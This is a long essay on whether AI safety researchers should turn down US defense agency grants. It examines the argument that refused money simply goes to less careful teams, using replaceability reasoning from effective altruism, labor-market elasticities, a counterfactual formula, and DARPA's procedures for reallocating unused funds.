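# Declining Defense Research Grants: Does Refused Money Simply Go to Someone Else?

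## The argument that refused money goes to less careful teams

US military and intelligence agencies fund some of the research that aims to make AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable. An AI safety researcher who hesitates to take this money often hears that refusing would achieve nothing, because the agency would give it to a team that cares less about safety. Philosophers who write about career choice discuss this reasoning more generally in terms of replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the work if a given person declined it. The argument came up in March 2026 in an exchange about a small project called AICRAFT.

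The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, paid for AICRAFT. It was run by AE Studio, a Los Angeles company of about 150 people that does commercial software work and research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. AE Studio invited alignment researchers to send a 500-word abstract by March 27 and promised to pick six for two-week pilots. In each pilot, the company's engineers would spend more than 60 hours testing the researcher's idea, while the researcher would spend about four hours and receive $1,000. AE Studio judged the applications itself and would recommend promising pilots to DARPA for a three-month extension. It particularly wanted ideas that would otherwise go untested, for instance because the researcher's employer did not support them or they fell outside what existing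 funders look for.

One reader objected in a comment under the announcement, on a forum where alignment researchers post their work. The reader argued that militaries are the worst possible actors for misuse, and that the point of aligning a military's AI is to let that military build the most dangerous systems it can. They compared the post to a petrochemical company recruiting at an environmental conference, and mentioned American actions in Iran and Venezuela. The reader also argued that AI systems need firm principles of peace and lawful conduct, which alignment to a military's wishes does not supply.

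The first answer to the objection was that AICRAFT came under budget category 6.1, which covers basic science, while work closer to application comes under 6.2 and 6.3. AICRAFT's defender likened 6.1 funding to grants from the civilian National Science Foundation (NSF). The second was that if alignment researchers refused all work funded by the Department of War (the current name for the Department of Defense), the department would still build AI systems with whoever remained, and those systems would be less well aligned. On this argument, the objector had put personal moral purity ahead of consequences.

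Neither side had results to cite, and there is still little evidence. AE Studio's index of its own work, updated on May 11, 2026, lists AICRAFT as an active line of research but gives no findings. Vaiana, who posts about AE Studio's alignment research, has announced a newer government-funded program with almost the same plan, including six researchers and two-week sprints. Applicants must now address one of six questions chosen by the company. Some part of the government evidently thought the format worth paying for, but that isn't evidence of what, if anything, the original pilots found.

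### Who offers the money, and how a proposal becomes an award

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It pays universities and companies, which it calls performers, to work in programs that usually last a few years. An official called the program manager designs each program and largely decides who receives the money.

Several of DARPA's recent programs deal with whether people can trust AI systems. One is CLARA, which opened in February 2026. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, reports that DARPA officials think adding automated reasoning onto a language model gives weak assurance. They want researchers to build the learning and reasoning parts together, so that logical proofs back up what the system does. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* reports awards of up to $2 million per project,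 for a 15-month first phase and an optional nine-month second phase. DARPA (2026) names three priorities for AI Forge, a university program developed with the NSF: interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its outputs), control (preventing harm from a model that may not be trustworthy) and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail).

Other parts of the military pay for similar work. The U.S. Air Force runs an AI accelerator with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its project list includes truthful and secure agents and "transparent value alignment", along with high-speed flight and models for intelligence and surveillance decisions. A researcher may therefore find her safety project listed with work she likes much less.

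DARPA says it funds this research because companies do not. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), many of the AI problems that matter most for national security remain underexplored because they have no immediate commercial use. If that is right, fewer people would work on these problems without the agency's money, which casts doubt on the idea that somebody will always do the work.

Before researchers can apply for an award, Congress appropriates money to the agency, a program manager designs a program and gets it approved, and the agency publishes a call for proposals. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) is a typical call. It is a broad agency announcement, which sets out a research problem and invites competing approaches instead of specifying a product. Researchers generally send a short abstract and then a full proposal. Reviewers assess the proposals, the program manager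 recommends which to fund, and contracting staff negotiate the budget and conditions. When the award takes effect, the agency obligates the money, which means it legally commits the money to that award.

The details vary by program. CLARA uses "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. In AI Forge, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a contractor collects the abstracts, a governing council invites some teams to pitch and chooses among them, and the contractor negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. Officials also use marketplaces to assess vendors' work in advance. AE Studio advertises that its work is rated "Awardable" on three of them, a status that makes a purchase easier but doesn't commit anyone to buying.

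What happens after a researcher drops out depends on when she does it. If she never applies, the reviewers choose among the other proposals without knowing she is missing. If she withdraws after selection, the program manager can fill the gap from the other proposals already reviewed. If she leaves once the project is under way, the agency has already obligated the money to her university, which may ask to put a colleague in charge. With AICRAFT, by contrast, a researcher who declined was refusing AE Studio, which already had DARPA's backing for the project, and she personally turned down $1,000. She mostly withheld an idea, along with whatever value her name would have added to the project.

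### Five premises

The argument is usually a single sentence. Written out, it needs five premises, in which the "next team" means the team that the agency would fund if the researcher declined:

1. The agency will spend the money anyway.
2. It will spend the money on the same subject.
3. The next team will be less careful.
4. Refusal has no other effect that matters.
5. The researcher has no better use for her time.

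If all five claims are true, she has a strong case for accepting. But they are about different things, so evidence for one gives little support to the others.

An investigator could use budget records to find out whether an agency spends refused money. The signs that it doesn't would be awards that the agency planned in a call but never made, programs that shrank after a performer withdrew, and appropriations that expired before anyone obligated them. AICRAFT is an easy case, because AE Studio had six places and could presumably fill an empty one from the other applications. A program that depends on one laboratory's rare skill is a harder case, because its manager might wait for that laboratory, redesign the work or give it up.

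Even where the agency spends the refused money, it may spend it on a different subject. A runner-up in CLARA would still be answering CLARA's call, so a refusal there probably changes the subject little. But a program manager who finds no acceptable runner-up may release the money, which could then pay for radar or drones. Officials call it reprogramming when the agency moves appropriated money away from the purpose it described to Congress, and the larger moves are documented. The most useful evidence would match each project that lost its team with whatever the agency paid for instead.

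The argument's moral force depends on the claim that the next team will be less careful, but the reply to the AICRAFT objector gave no evidence for it. Testing the claim requires a definition of "careful". It might mean that a team reports its failed safety tests, withholds details that would help an attacker, or is willing to tell a program manager that a system is not ready. One could then compare the teams that agencies funded with those that narrowly missed out, or the original performers with those who took over from them. The claim looks weak for AICRAFT, because the seventh-best applicant would also have had an alignment idea to test, and the same evaluators would have chosen that person. It is more plausible for a call open to any defense contractor, where the people who drop out on grounds of conscience may be the ones who would have raised awkward questions.

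AE Studio's hopes for AICRAFT count against the premise that refusal does nothing except send the money to another team. The company presented the project as the first direct engagement between DARPA and alignment researchers, and said that success would build the case for much larger government spending on alignment. If a handful of acceptances could do that, a shortage of applicants could presumably weaken the case. People who see a researcher accept or refuse money also infer what the researcher thinks of the funder. The objector shared this concern, complaining in part that an AI safety forum should not welcome such a call at all. One could test the premise by asking program managers whether refusals had ever led them to change a program's terms, and by checking whether colleagues of those who refused did the same.

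The last premise is about opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the researcher's time. This hardly matters for AICRAFT, since most people can find four hours. AI Forge requires the lead researcher to give at least 20 percent effort for 12 months, according to GovSignals, or about one working day a week. Some civilian funders would pay for that day. The UK AI Security Institute supports the Alignment Project, a fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 alignment projects in its first round, roughly £450,000 each. A particular researcher may not be able to get such a grant, so the relevant evidence is which offers she has and what people in her position did after turning down defense money.

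One false premise is enough to break the argument, but it does not follow that she should refuse. If the agency would leave the money unspent, her refusal would stop a piece of research, and whether that is good depends on what the research would have done. AE Studio and the objector agree on many of the facts here but disagree about values. AE Studio holds that alignment makes AI dependable enough for military use, and writes that the country that fields aligned AI "gets AI it can trust with the mission". Its *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* presents research on AI critics as a sign that alignment can be "an efficiency gain rather than a cost". *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* likewise presents that program as a welcome way to get alignment research into government and military applications. The objector also expects alignment research to make AI more useful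 to the military but dreads that result, so evidence about where refused money goes will not settle their dispute.

### Fungible money and replaceable people

Money is fungible, meaning that an amount refused or saved in one place can be spent in another. Work is replaceable if somebody else would do it. People who say "the money will go to someone else anyway" are making a claim about fungibility, but they usually want to conclude that the work is replaceable, which does not follow from that claim.

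In AICRAFT, the money was almost perfectly fungible, but the work was close to irreplaceable. If one of the six researchers had pulled out in time, AE Studio could have given the engineers' two weeks to another applicant. But it had asked for ideas that had no other outlet. To the extent that it got them, the abandoned idea would have stayed untested while the engineers tested a different one. The newer program has six set questions, which should make researchers easier to replace, because two people who propose to answer the same question are closer substitutes. The reverse of AICRAFT also occurs. In a narrowly worded program, the money may have to stay where it is even though several teams could do the job about equally well.

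The argument also needs replaceability to be both high and low. Refusing is pointless if the next team would do much the same work to much the same standard, but harmful if it would do the work noticeably worse. People often make both claims together, but the claims imply different values for the counterfactual difference, which is what happens if the researcher accepts minus what would have happened if she had refused. If the next team is about as good, the difference is about zero, which removes a reason to refuse but also any reason to accept beyond the stipend. The difference is positive if the next team is worse, and its size depends entirely on how much worse that team is.

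The defender of AICRAFT made the "harmful" claim about a world in which alignment researchers collectively refuse defense money. The claim is believable there, because a department that has lost the whole field must hire from outside it. If only one researcher declines an offer, her place probably goes to someone similar, and any loss is small. The loss grows as more people refuse and the department moves down its list of applicants. To infer the harm of her own refusal from the harm of mass refusal, she would need to know how steeply applicant quality falls, and the reply gave no estimate of that.

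## How to calculate the difference one researcher makes

Replaceability reasoning spread through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' time and money. The movement's early writers were advising graduates on careers, but like a researcher offered defense money, they had to work out how to subtract what would have happened anyway. Between 2012 and 2015, they found several mistakes in their first answer.

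### From one replacement to a chain of them

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher MacAskill (2013) imagined a graduate called Sophie who could work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country. If she saves ten lives a week, that seems to be the difference she makes. But charity jobs attract many applicants, so if Sophie turned the job down, the charity would hire someone else, perhaps a slightly less efficient doctor who would save nine. Her counterfactual difference is then one life a week. MacAskill concluded that she could do more good by taking a well-paid job and giving away most of her salary, because whoever took that job in her place would probably donate very little. The example's figures are extreme, and he guessed that about half the benefit of a typical charity job would happen without the person who holds it.

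The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours had already applied the idea to harmful work in *The replaceability effect*, which supposed for the sake of argument that investment banking does a lot of damage. If an ethically minded applicant stays away, the bank hires somebody who probably cares less about ethics and gives less to charity, so the applicant adds only a little harm by joining. AICRAFT's defender made much the same argument about the Department of War. *The replaceability effect* did concede that some harm remains, and that nobody should take such a job without planning to do something good with it. Its sequel, *Collective Action* (2012), raised a separate problem: people who all reason this way may do worse together than if they had coordinated.

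Sophie's calculation stops after one step, leaving out what the other doctor does when she takes the job. Suppose he goes to a clinic that would otherwise have had no doctor, and saves eight lives a week there. Sophie's difference is then nine lives a week, one at the charity and eight at the clinic. If the clinic could instead have hired a third doctor who would have saved seven, the total so far is only two, and we also need to count what the third doctor does instead. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called the one-step comparison the Simple Analysis and criticised it for ignoring this "Iteration Effect". His Sophisticated Analysis adds up the effects along the whole displacement chain, the series of moves that follows when one person takes or leaves a post. Todd also argued that these consequences, properly calculated, usually settle which career is ethically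 better, even after allowing for moral constraints and harmful signals.

Few people could trace such a chain in practice. In *Replaceability*, Christiano (2013) tried to reason about where it ends. He gave a series of progressively less naive answers, though he admitted that he did not know whether the later ones were sound. The first counts only the direct results of a job. The second assumes that someone else would do the job, and counts only the worker's salary and whatever she would do differently from her substitute. He then added that an extra worker lowers the wage slightly, so employers pay for slightly more work. He also followed the displaced workers from job to job, and suggested that after enough moves the newcomer has simply added one worker to the economy, whichever job she took. On this view, a researcher who joins any project adds the research that funders would have paid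 for next if they had had one more person. In his final version, people choose jobs partly for moral reasons, and each person who does so slightly changes what the workforce as a whole is willing to do.

That argument holds only in a large market where many people could do either job. Christiano noted that it fails for someone whose values lead her to take jobs no one else would consider. AI safety is a small field and some of its members have unusual values, so a researcher with a defense offer can't assume the chain will cancel out her choice. She has to ask what the next team would otherwise do.

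In July 2015 Todd withdrew the simple version on behalf of 80,000 Hours in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He had seen people use it to dismiss the harm they would do in a bad job or the good they would do at a charity. Both groups had reasoned that because their true impact was smaller than it looked, it was negligible. But if the true impact is half the apparent one, a job that appears to do a large amount of harm still does a lot.

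Todd gave three reasons why the true figure might not be small:

- The employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary.
- The person who got the offer was the top candidate, and may be much better than the second.
- The person who would otherwise have taken the job is free to do something useful elsewhere.

All three reasons apply to grants. A program manager may find no other acceptable proposal, or only a much weaker one. People who defend taking defense money usually forget the third reason. If the researcher accepts, the next team goes back to its other work, which also has some value.

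80,000 Hours ended the post with an apology, admitting that it had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view, had used it as a partial defense of potentially harmful jobs, and had been slow to correct people who misused it. Todd worried that some readers had turned down good jobs as a result, including jobs at 80,000 Hours. He still thought people should compare their choice with what would have happened otherwise. But the answer, he thought, varied so much from case to case that anyone relying on it should investigate, for instance by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. A researcher can similarly ask a program manager what would happen to the money if they declined the grant.

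### How much work disappears when one person withdraws

Economists' standard estimate of how much a market makes up for one missing worker depends on elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity supplied or demanded changes when the price changes by one percent. Here, e_d is the elasticity of demand and e_s is the elasticity of supply, both written as positive numbers.

Imagine a market that employs 100 people at the going wage, and suppose that one of them leaves. Employers are now one percent short. They bid wages up by some small amount, x percent. At the higher wage they want e_d × x percent fewer workers, while e_s × x percent more workers come forward. The two responses together must close the one percent gap, so x = 1/(e_s + e_d). Employment has fallen by e_d × x percent of 100 posts. One person's withdrawal therefore removes

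e_d / (e_s + e_d)

of a post.

Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* uses this fraction for something slightly different, the share of the gains from a new applicant that goes to applicants rather than firms. In 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan works out how many extra jobs of a given type result when one more person enters the field. The answer is always between zero and one, and it is one half if the two elasticities are equal.

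O'Keeffe-O'Donovan thought the figure would be near zero where a regulator fixes the number of places, as with British medical training. He expected it to be below a half in banking, because bankers can easily move to other work when pay falls, and above a half in charities, whose staff are reluctant to leave the sector. For very specialised jobs, he thought the market model stopped applying and the figure was close to one. His example was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had said it struggled to find suitable staff.

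An agency's program could resemble any of these cases. If a call has a fixed number of awards and a long queue of good proposals, it works like a medical school, and one refusal removes almost no research. If the program manager has money left over and too few acceptable proposals, each refusal may remove a whole project. Kuhn called the equivalent practice in companies "threshold hiring" and gave the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that he said hired every qualified person it could find. One reader replied that a firm sets its threshold according to the supply of applicants and will lower it if people leave the field. A program manager with fewer good proposals might likewise accept one that she would have rejected last year.

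#### A program with a fixed budget

Suppose an agency spends a fixed budget on a program. The number of projects it can buy is the budget divided by the price of a project, so if the price rises by one percent, the number falls by very nearly one percent. A fixed budget therefore implies e_d = 1, and the fraction becomes 1/(1 + e_s).

For example, an agency has a budget of $20 million, enough for ten projects at $2 million each, and one team withdraws. At the old price, the program is now ten percent short. If e_s is 3, each one percent increase in price brings in three percent more work from other teams. A 2.5 percent increase therefore closes the gap, because other teams supply 7.5 percent more work and the agency can afford 2.5 percent less. The agency ends up with 9.75 projects at about $2.05 million each, so the refusal has removed a quarter of a project, which matches the formula.

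The agency in this example spends all the refused money but still gets less research, because some of the money goes to paying other teams more. So refusing a grant can make a difference even if the money is certain to be spent on the same subject.

The quarter is an average over many refusals: the agency fully replaces most refused projects but loses a few entirely. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan defended this way of counting by arguing that if 1,000 extra workers would change a market, one extra worker must on average have a thousandth of that effect, even if most employers never notice a single person. "Price" in this model also includes terms other than the size of the award. DARPA caps CLARA awards at $2 million, so it would have to attract reluctant teams in other ways, such as lighter reporting or more freedom to publish. If DARPA changes none of its terms, the market model doesn't apply, and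 the effect of a refusal depends on whether other acceptable proposals are waiting.

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the elasticities. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan cited two studies of how readily nurses supply their labor to a single hospital, one putting the elasticity between 1.3 and 3.8 and the other at 0.1. With a fixed budget, those numbers imply that one withdrawal removes between a fifth and nine-tenths of a post. Nurses are also much easier to study than AI safety researchers. In a comment under Kuhn's post, Todd suggested a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets. That range rules out the claim that refusal never changes the amount of work, but it doesn't help much with a particular offer.

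### A formula for one offer

Elasticities count posts and treat everyone who might fill them as equally good. The argument for taking defense money depends on the next team being worse, so the calculation needs terms for the quality of the work as well as its quantity. Six quantities are enough:

- G is the value of the grant work if the researcher does it.
- A is the value of what she would do instead.
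- N is the value of the grant work if the next team does it.
- B is the value of what the next team would do instead.
- p is the chance that the money goes to the next team if she refuses.
- E is the value of whatever else the money would pay for.

All the values must be in the same unit and cover the same period, and any of them can be negative. Someone who expects the research to make war more likely would give G and N negative values.

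If the researcher accepts, she does the grant work and the next team carries on with its alternative. The total value is G + B. If she refuses, she does her alternative, worth A. With probability p the next team then takes the grant and produces N. With probability 1 − p it carries on with its alternative and the money goes to the other use, which together are worth B + E. The expected value of refusing is therefore

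A + pN + (1 − p)(B + E).

Subtracting this from G + B gives the counterfactual difference, D:

D = (G − A) − p(N − B) − (1 − p)E.

The first bracket is what the researcher gains by switching from her alternative to the grant. The second is what the next team would have gained by switching, multiplied by the chance that that team would have got the money. The last term is the expected value of the other use. If D is positive, accepting has better consequences than declining, among those counted. The sum leaves out any influence she has on the program's design and anything other people infer from her choice.

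MacAskill's first calculation for Sophie is the special case in which p is 1 and A equals B, so D is G − N, or ten lives minus nine. A and B account for the displacement chain. If another group would pick up the work that the next team drops, B should include only what is actually lost, and the same goes for A. Without better evidence, a rough starting value for p is the elasticity fraction, e_s/(e_s + e_d), which is the share of the work that survives a withdrawal. In the example of the ten projects, p would be 0.75 and E would be the value of the extra money that the other teams received.

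The formula also shows when it matters where refused money goes. D changes with p only to the extent that N − B differs from E. If the next team would do about as much good with the grant, net of what it gives up, as the agency would do by spending the money another way, the researcher doesn't need to estimate p. If the agency would otherwise fund a weapons program that she strongly opposes, her decision may depend on p.

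#### When the next team is certain to get the money

People who say "someone else will do it" are assuming that p = 1. The term for other uses then drops out, and D becomes (G − A) − (N − B). On consequences alone, the researcher should accept if her move to the grant work would add more than the next team's move would. This is a question of comparative advantage, so the answer depends on which assignment of the two teams to the two jobs produces more in total, not on which team would do the grant work better.

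Suppose Sophie's other job would save six lives a week and her replacement's other job would save four. If Sophie takes the charity post, she saves 10 and he saves 4, for a total of 14. If he takes it, she saves 6 and he saves 9, for a total of 15. Although she is the better doctor in both places, she should turn the charity down because her advantage over him is larger elsewhere.

If the next team is less careful, N is lower than G, but the researcher still needs to know A and B. If a civilian funder has offered her work that few others could do, A may be high enough to outweigh the benefit of her greater care on the defense project. B can also weaken the usual argument for accepting the grant. A careless team that loses the grant may spend the year on something worse, such as rushing an untested product to market, in which case there is some advantage in letting it do the defense work.

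### Whether a worse replacement excuses harm

A researcher might accept that D is positive and still think it wrong to take the money. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example in 1973. As MacAskill retells it, George opposes chemical weapons, and a factory that makes them offers him a job. If he declines, another man will take the job with far greater zeal and get many more weapons made. Here G is negative but N is much more negative, so D is positive. Williams held that George's deep moral commitments still give him a strong ethical reason to refuse. The keener chemist plays the same role here as the less careful team does in arguments for taking defense money.

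Williams thought that what would happen otherwise can matter. In a companion example, Jim can save 19 people by killing one person whom others would kill anyway. Williams thought utilitarians, who judge acts by their results, were probably right that Jim should do it. But he objected that they make the answer look obvious and cannot explain why Jim should feel torn.

A 2015 post by 80,000 Hours gives a starker example, in which a hitman is about to shoot someone. It would still be wrong to shoot the victim first. Most moral theories that don't rest entirely on consequences agree, so the fact that a harm would have happened anyway can't be a complete excuse. But nobody benefits if someone shoots the victim before the hitman does, whereas 19 people live if Jim acts. The example therefore refutes the bare claim that "someone else would have done it", but not a researcher's claim that people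 will be safer because she took the grant.

MacAskill set out conditions under which the charge that a worker does harm is weaker if someone else would probably have taken the job. He excluded "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing from his argument, but meant it to cover "morally controversial" ones, including work for a company in the arms industry.

MacAskill's first condition is that nobody ends up worse off than they would have been if the replacement had taken the job. His example is an engineer at a petrochemical company. Carbon dioxide harms everyone slightly, so if she causes no more emissions than her replacement would have, she makes no one worse off. Her donations also make some people better off. Defense research will rarely meet this condition. Two teams would build different tools, the military would use them in different places, and some people would be harmed who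 otherwise would not have been.

When taking a job changes who is harmed, MacAskill required that the person foresee the harm but not intend it. He compared a financial trader who does less damage than her replacement would to someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does at least as much damage as the replacement would, the good she achieves must be much greater than the harm. A researcher who studies interpretability for AI Forge could plausibly say that she foresees military uses but doesn't intend to hurt anyone. That would be hard to say about work meant to make a weapon deadlier, and George certainly couldn't say it about his factory.

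MacAskill's main historical example was Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, used the profits to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else would have. The comparison fits AI safety research badly, because Schindler limited the harm by doing the job worse than his replacement would have. George would have done the same by lacking enthusiasm. The safety researcher says she will limit the harm by doing the job better. If her careful research stops a system from attacking the wrong people, her skill reduces harm. But if it mainly persuades commanders to use a system they would otherwise have distrusted, she may do more harm than a less able team would have.

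On integrity, MacAskill granted that Williams might be right about George. But he argued that integrity gives no reason to refuse if a person has no commitment against the work, or if her commitment rests on a mistake. Friedrich Engels hated capitalism but worked for a capitalist firm to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thought he showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving. This argument applies to a researcher who refuses defense money only because she wants fewer people to die in wars, since her refusal defeats its purpose if accepting would save lives. It doesn't apply to someone committed to not helping build weapons herself, because her commitment doesn't rest on a factual error.

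The Oxford Uehiro Centre's post *If you want to do the most good* objected that replaceability alone places no limit on what a person may do. A drug dealer or a man dropping a nuclear bomb could also say that somebody worse was ready to take his place. MacAskill had said that a morally sensitive person probably couldn't bring herself to do reprehensible work, and that such work would damage the reputation of people who give to charity. The post replied that people who commit terrible crimes often think well of themselves, and that the drug lord Pablo Escobar built schools and health centers. This answers those two practical points well, but the post deliberately set aside MacAskill's other reasons, and his requirement about intention already rules out a hitman.

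In a comment on the Oxford Uehiro Centre post, Richard Yetter Chappell proposed a clearer boundary, under which replaceability can count when a job causes harm indirectly but not when it involves gross violations of people's rights. The post's author replied with the example of ten hitmen who each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill on its own, yet all ten are doing something reprehensible. Weapons research raises the same difficulty, since a finished system may draw on the work of hundreds of people, none of whom fires it. Chappell's boundary works better for basic research with many possible uses than for a project that supplies one part of a particular weapon.

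*Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, a later 80,000 Hours article that MacAskill co-wrote, is more cautious. It advises against careers that directly cause serious harm, even for people who expect that someone else would take the job and that the benefits outweigh the damage. One reason is that such people tend to overestimate the benefits, especially if they stand to gain personally. Another is moral uncertainty. The article cites a survey of 931 philosophers in which only about 24 percent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only results matter. Staking a career on that view would therefore be rash. The article suggests that benefits about 100 times larger than the harms might justify breaking an ordinary moral rule, while benefits only two to five times larger might be enough if the harm is a side effect. These figures are rough impressions of what philosophers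 think, not measurements.

The article lists weapons development among the jobs its authors would probably rule out, though they did not research the list thoroughly. They are more open to careers in national security, where people may do significant harm but may also prevent a great deal, including harm from AI. A safety grant from a defense agency could fit either description, so a researcher would still need to examine the particular project.

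Even a researcher who is sure that accepting would do more good may not have a duty to accept. In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Cholbi agrees that some jobs, such as developing deadlier biological weapons, are wrong in themselves. For other jobs, he argues that people need only do their fair share. He describes Gina, a biochemist who could lobby for a drug that would save hundreds of children a year but would prefer a research post. Several of her classmates could do the lobbying, so Cholbi sees no reason why it has to be Gina. In this case, being replaceable helps justify declining. But Gina's classmates are well qualified, and a researcher whose only likely replacement is careless would find it harder to use the same defense.

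## What an agency does with money a researcher refuses

People who say that refused money goes to someone else are combining two of the five premises: that the agency will spend the money anyway, and that it will spend it on the same subject. In practice, officials can do five things with the money:

1. Fund another proposal from the same call.
2. Enlarge the awards of teams already in the program.
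3. Move the money to another program in the same office.
4. Give it up to another purpose in the department.
5. Leave it unspent until their legal authority to use it runs out.

Only the first of the five gives the money to another team in the sense the argument requires. The rules for all five are public, but most of the decisions are not. Under DARPA's internal guide to running its calls (DARPA 2023), a program manager may discuss the strengths and weaknesses of a team's own proposal but may not reveal how many proposals arrived or how many she chose. Outsiders can therefore find out what DARPA is allowed to do with a refused award, but they can rarely find out what it did.

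A researcher who wants to ask about her own case should do it early. DARPA encourages program managers to talk openly with researchers until proposals arrive. After that, every exchange has to go through the contracting officer, who handles the legal side of the award.

### Another proposal from the same call

DARPA's reviewers don't have to rank proposals against each other, so there may be no official runner-up. They judge each proposal against the published criteria and mark it selectable or not selectable. A selectable proposal must have strengths that outweigh its weaknesses and no flaws that would take extensive negotiation to fix. The program manager then decides which selectable proposals to fund in full or in part, and which to label "Selectable, Not Recommended for Funding".

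That label is the nearest thing DARPA has to a waiting list. The program manager must write down why she isn't funding each proposal that receives it, and her reason largely determines whether the proposal could replace one that drops out. If she ran out of money, a refusal frees funds for it. If she passed over a proposal because it duplicated a stronger one, it becomes the natural replacement when the stronger team withdraws, and it would produce very similar work. If she thought the idea too risky, that objection remains after another team refuses its grant.

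DARPA has a standard label for good proposals that it doesn't fund, so it presumably expects to have some. It could fund one of these when a researcher refuses a grant, but the label doesn't show how often program managers do this, and they have no duty to. Under its *Proposer Instructions* (2024), which apply to all its broad agency announcements, DARPA reserves the right to select "all, some, one, or none" of the proposals. It can also drop a chosen team if the two sides fail to agree on terms within a reasonable time.

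If no acceptable proposals are left, the program manager can lower her standards somewhat. She may override a reviewer who marked a proposal not selectable, but she has to record her reasons, and the director of her office must approve the award. The director can also replace her choices with his own. If no award in a call will exceed $2 million, he may let her be the only reviewer. Which team gets the money next may then depend mostly on her judgment, which is another reason to talk to her before applying.

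### Larger awards for teams already in the program

DARPA can also spend refused money without adding a team. It may accept only part of a proposal, agree in advance on a price for optional extra work, and pay for a project in stages.

Suppose a program manager has $4 million and three good proposals that cost $2 million each. She funds the first in full and half of each of the others. If the first team then refuses, she can fund the other two in full. She still spends all the refused money on the same subject, but the program has two teams instead of three. In the formula from the previous section, the value of this extra work belongs in E, the value of whatever else the money would pay for. No new team replaces the first, so the researcher should ask what the existing teams would do with more money.

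DARPA sometimes enlarges awards. A team can apply for extra money, typically no more than $250,000, to hire someone with business experience who will plan how to bring its technology to market. In 2026, DARPA offered winners of its Young Faculty Award an option worth up to $350,000 for a graduate student. As far as DARPA's descriptions show, neither sum came from a refused grant, so these cases show only that the agency can add money to a project. The first case also suggests that money from a refused safety grant might pay for something other than research.

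### Another program in the same office

The office director has more freedom than the program manager. He can withdraw approval and funding for a program altogether, and he has other programs to support.

Some of those programs have little to do with safety. DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026) seeks groups of AI agents that can carry out long missions without a central planner. DICE and AI Forge both belong to DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office. DICE includes work on keeping such agents under human control, but its purpose is to make them useful in combat. If a researcher refused AI Forge money because she opposed military autonomy, and that money moved to DICE, she would have helped to pay for more military autonomy.

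The office may also spend the money through a standing call, which means it doesn't have to design a new program. DARPA's offices can keep these calls open indefinitely as long as they advertise them again each year, and researchers can propose anything that fits the office's mission. For instance, DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2024) took abstracts from October 2024 until October 2025.

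No public case shows money from a refused safety grant moving by either route, though such a move might leave little trace. Congress sees DARPA's budget in lines that each cover several programs, and moving money within a line attracts much less attention than moving it between lines. It is therefore less certain that the money will stay on the same subject than that DARPA will spend it.

### Another purpose in the department

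Money can also leave DARPA. The Defense Department can move amounts up to a set limit from one budget line to another on its own, but it needs approval from congressional committees to move more or to start a program that Congress hasn't seen. To take money out of the research account, for example to buy fuel, it needs separate legal authority, which Congress limits each year.

A refused safety grant of $1 million or $2 million would normally be too small to need the committees' approval by itself. But officials often fund a new need by combining money that several programs haven't used, so the refused grant could become part of a larger move. The request to Congress for that move would list the programs that lost money, but probably not the researcher who refused the grant.

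The department's financial officials seem unlikely to move money from a single refused grant to another purpose, since the program manager and her office director would both have had a chance to use it first. This becomes more likely if many researchers refuse, because a program that can't find enough acceptable teams accumulates unused money, which those officials look for when they have something else to pay for.

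### Money that nobody spends

DARPA sometimes has good reason to fund none of the proposals it receives. An office director who thinks a call for proposals was unclear can tell the program manager to cancel it and issue a new one. DARPA also warns teams in their selection letters that it need not make an award if negotiations fail, and that they are not yet authorized to incur costs.

But when DARPA cancels a call, it keeps the money and can still use it in any of the ways described above. The money goes unspent only if officials run out of time. Congress generally gives the military two years to obligate research money. After the second fiscal year ends on September 30, DARPA can no longer use what remains for new awards. For five more years it can use the money to pay bills and make adjustments on existing awards, and then the balance is canceled.

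Officials have strong reasons not to leave refused money unspent. The department tracks how quickly its research organizations obligate and spend their budgets. According to an October 2026 announcement reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, a recent review concluded that these rates help with financial oversight but don't measure whether the research achieved anything. Congressional committees also treat slow spending as evidence that a program asked for too much, and have cut research budgets for it, including DARPA's. A program manager who leaves money unused may therefore lose it and receive less the next year.

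The economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney studied the effect of such deadlines in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017). Using data on federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, they found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week during the rest of the year. Information technology projects that began at the end of the year received substantially lower quality ratings. The Justice Department, which could carry some unspent technology money into later years, had only a small rise in spending at the end of the year.

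The study supports the premise that an agency will spend refused money, and suggests that the agency may spend it badly if the refusal comes late in the fiscal year. But the study covers all kinds of federal purchases, many of them paid with money that expires after one year, and its ratings are for computer systems. DARPA has two years to use its research money, so its year-end rush is probably milder. Nobody has shown that research projects funded in September turn out worse than those funded in March.

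### Why the timing of a refusal matters

If DARPA issues a new call to replace a team, it must give researchers at least 45 days to send proposals. Its sample timetable then allows 28 days to check for conflicts of interest, review the proposals and get the office director's approval. On that timetable, negotiations start at least 73 days after the call.

If a researcher withdraws in mid-August, six weeks before the money expires, the program manager has no time for a new call. She could fund a proposal that reviewers have already approved, but she would still have to negotiate the award. Paying an existing team for optional work that she has already priced would often be quicker. A late refusal is therefore more likely to expand someone else's project than to bring in a new team.

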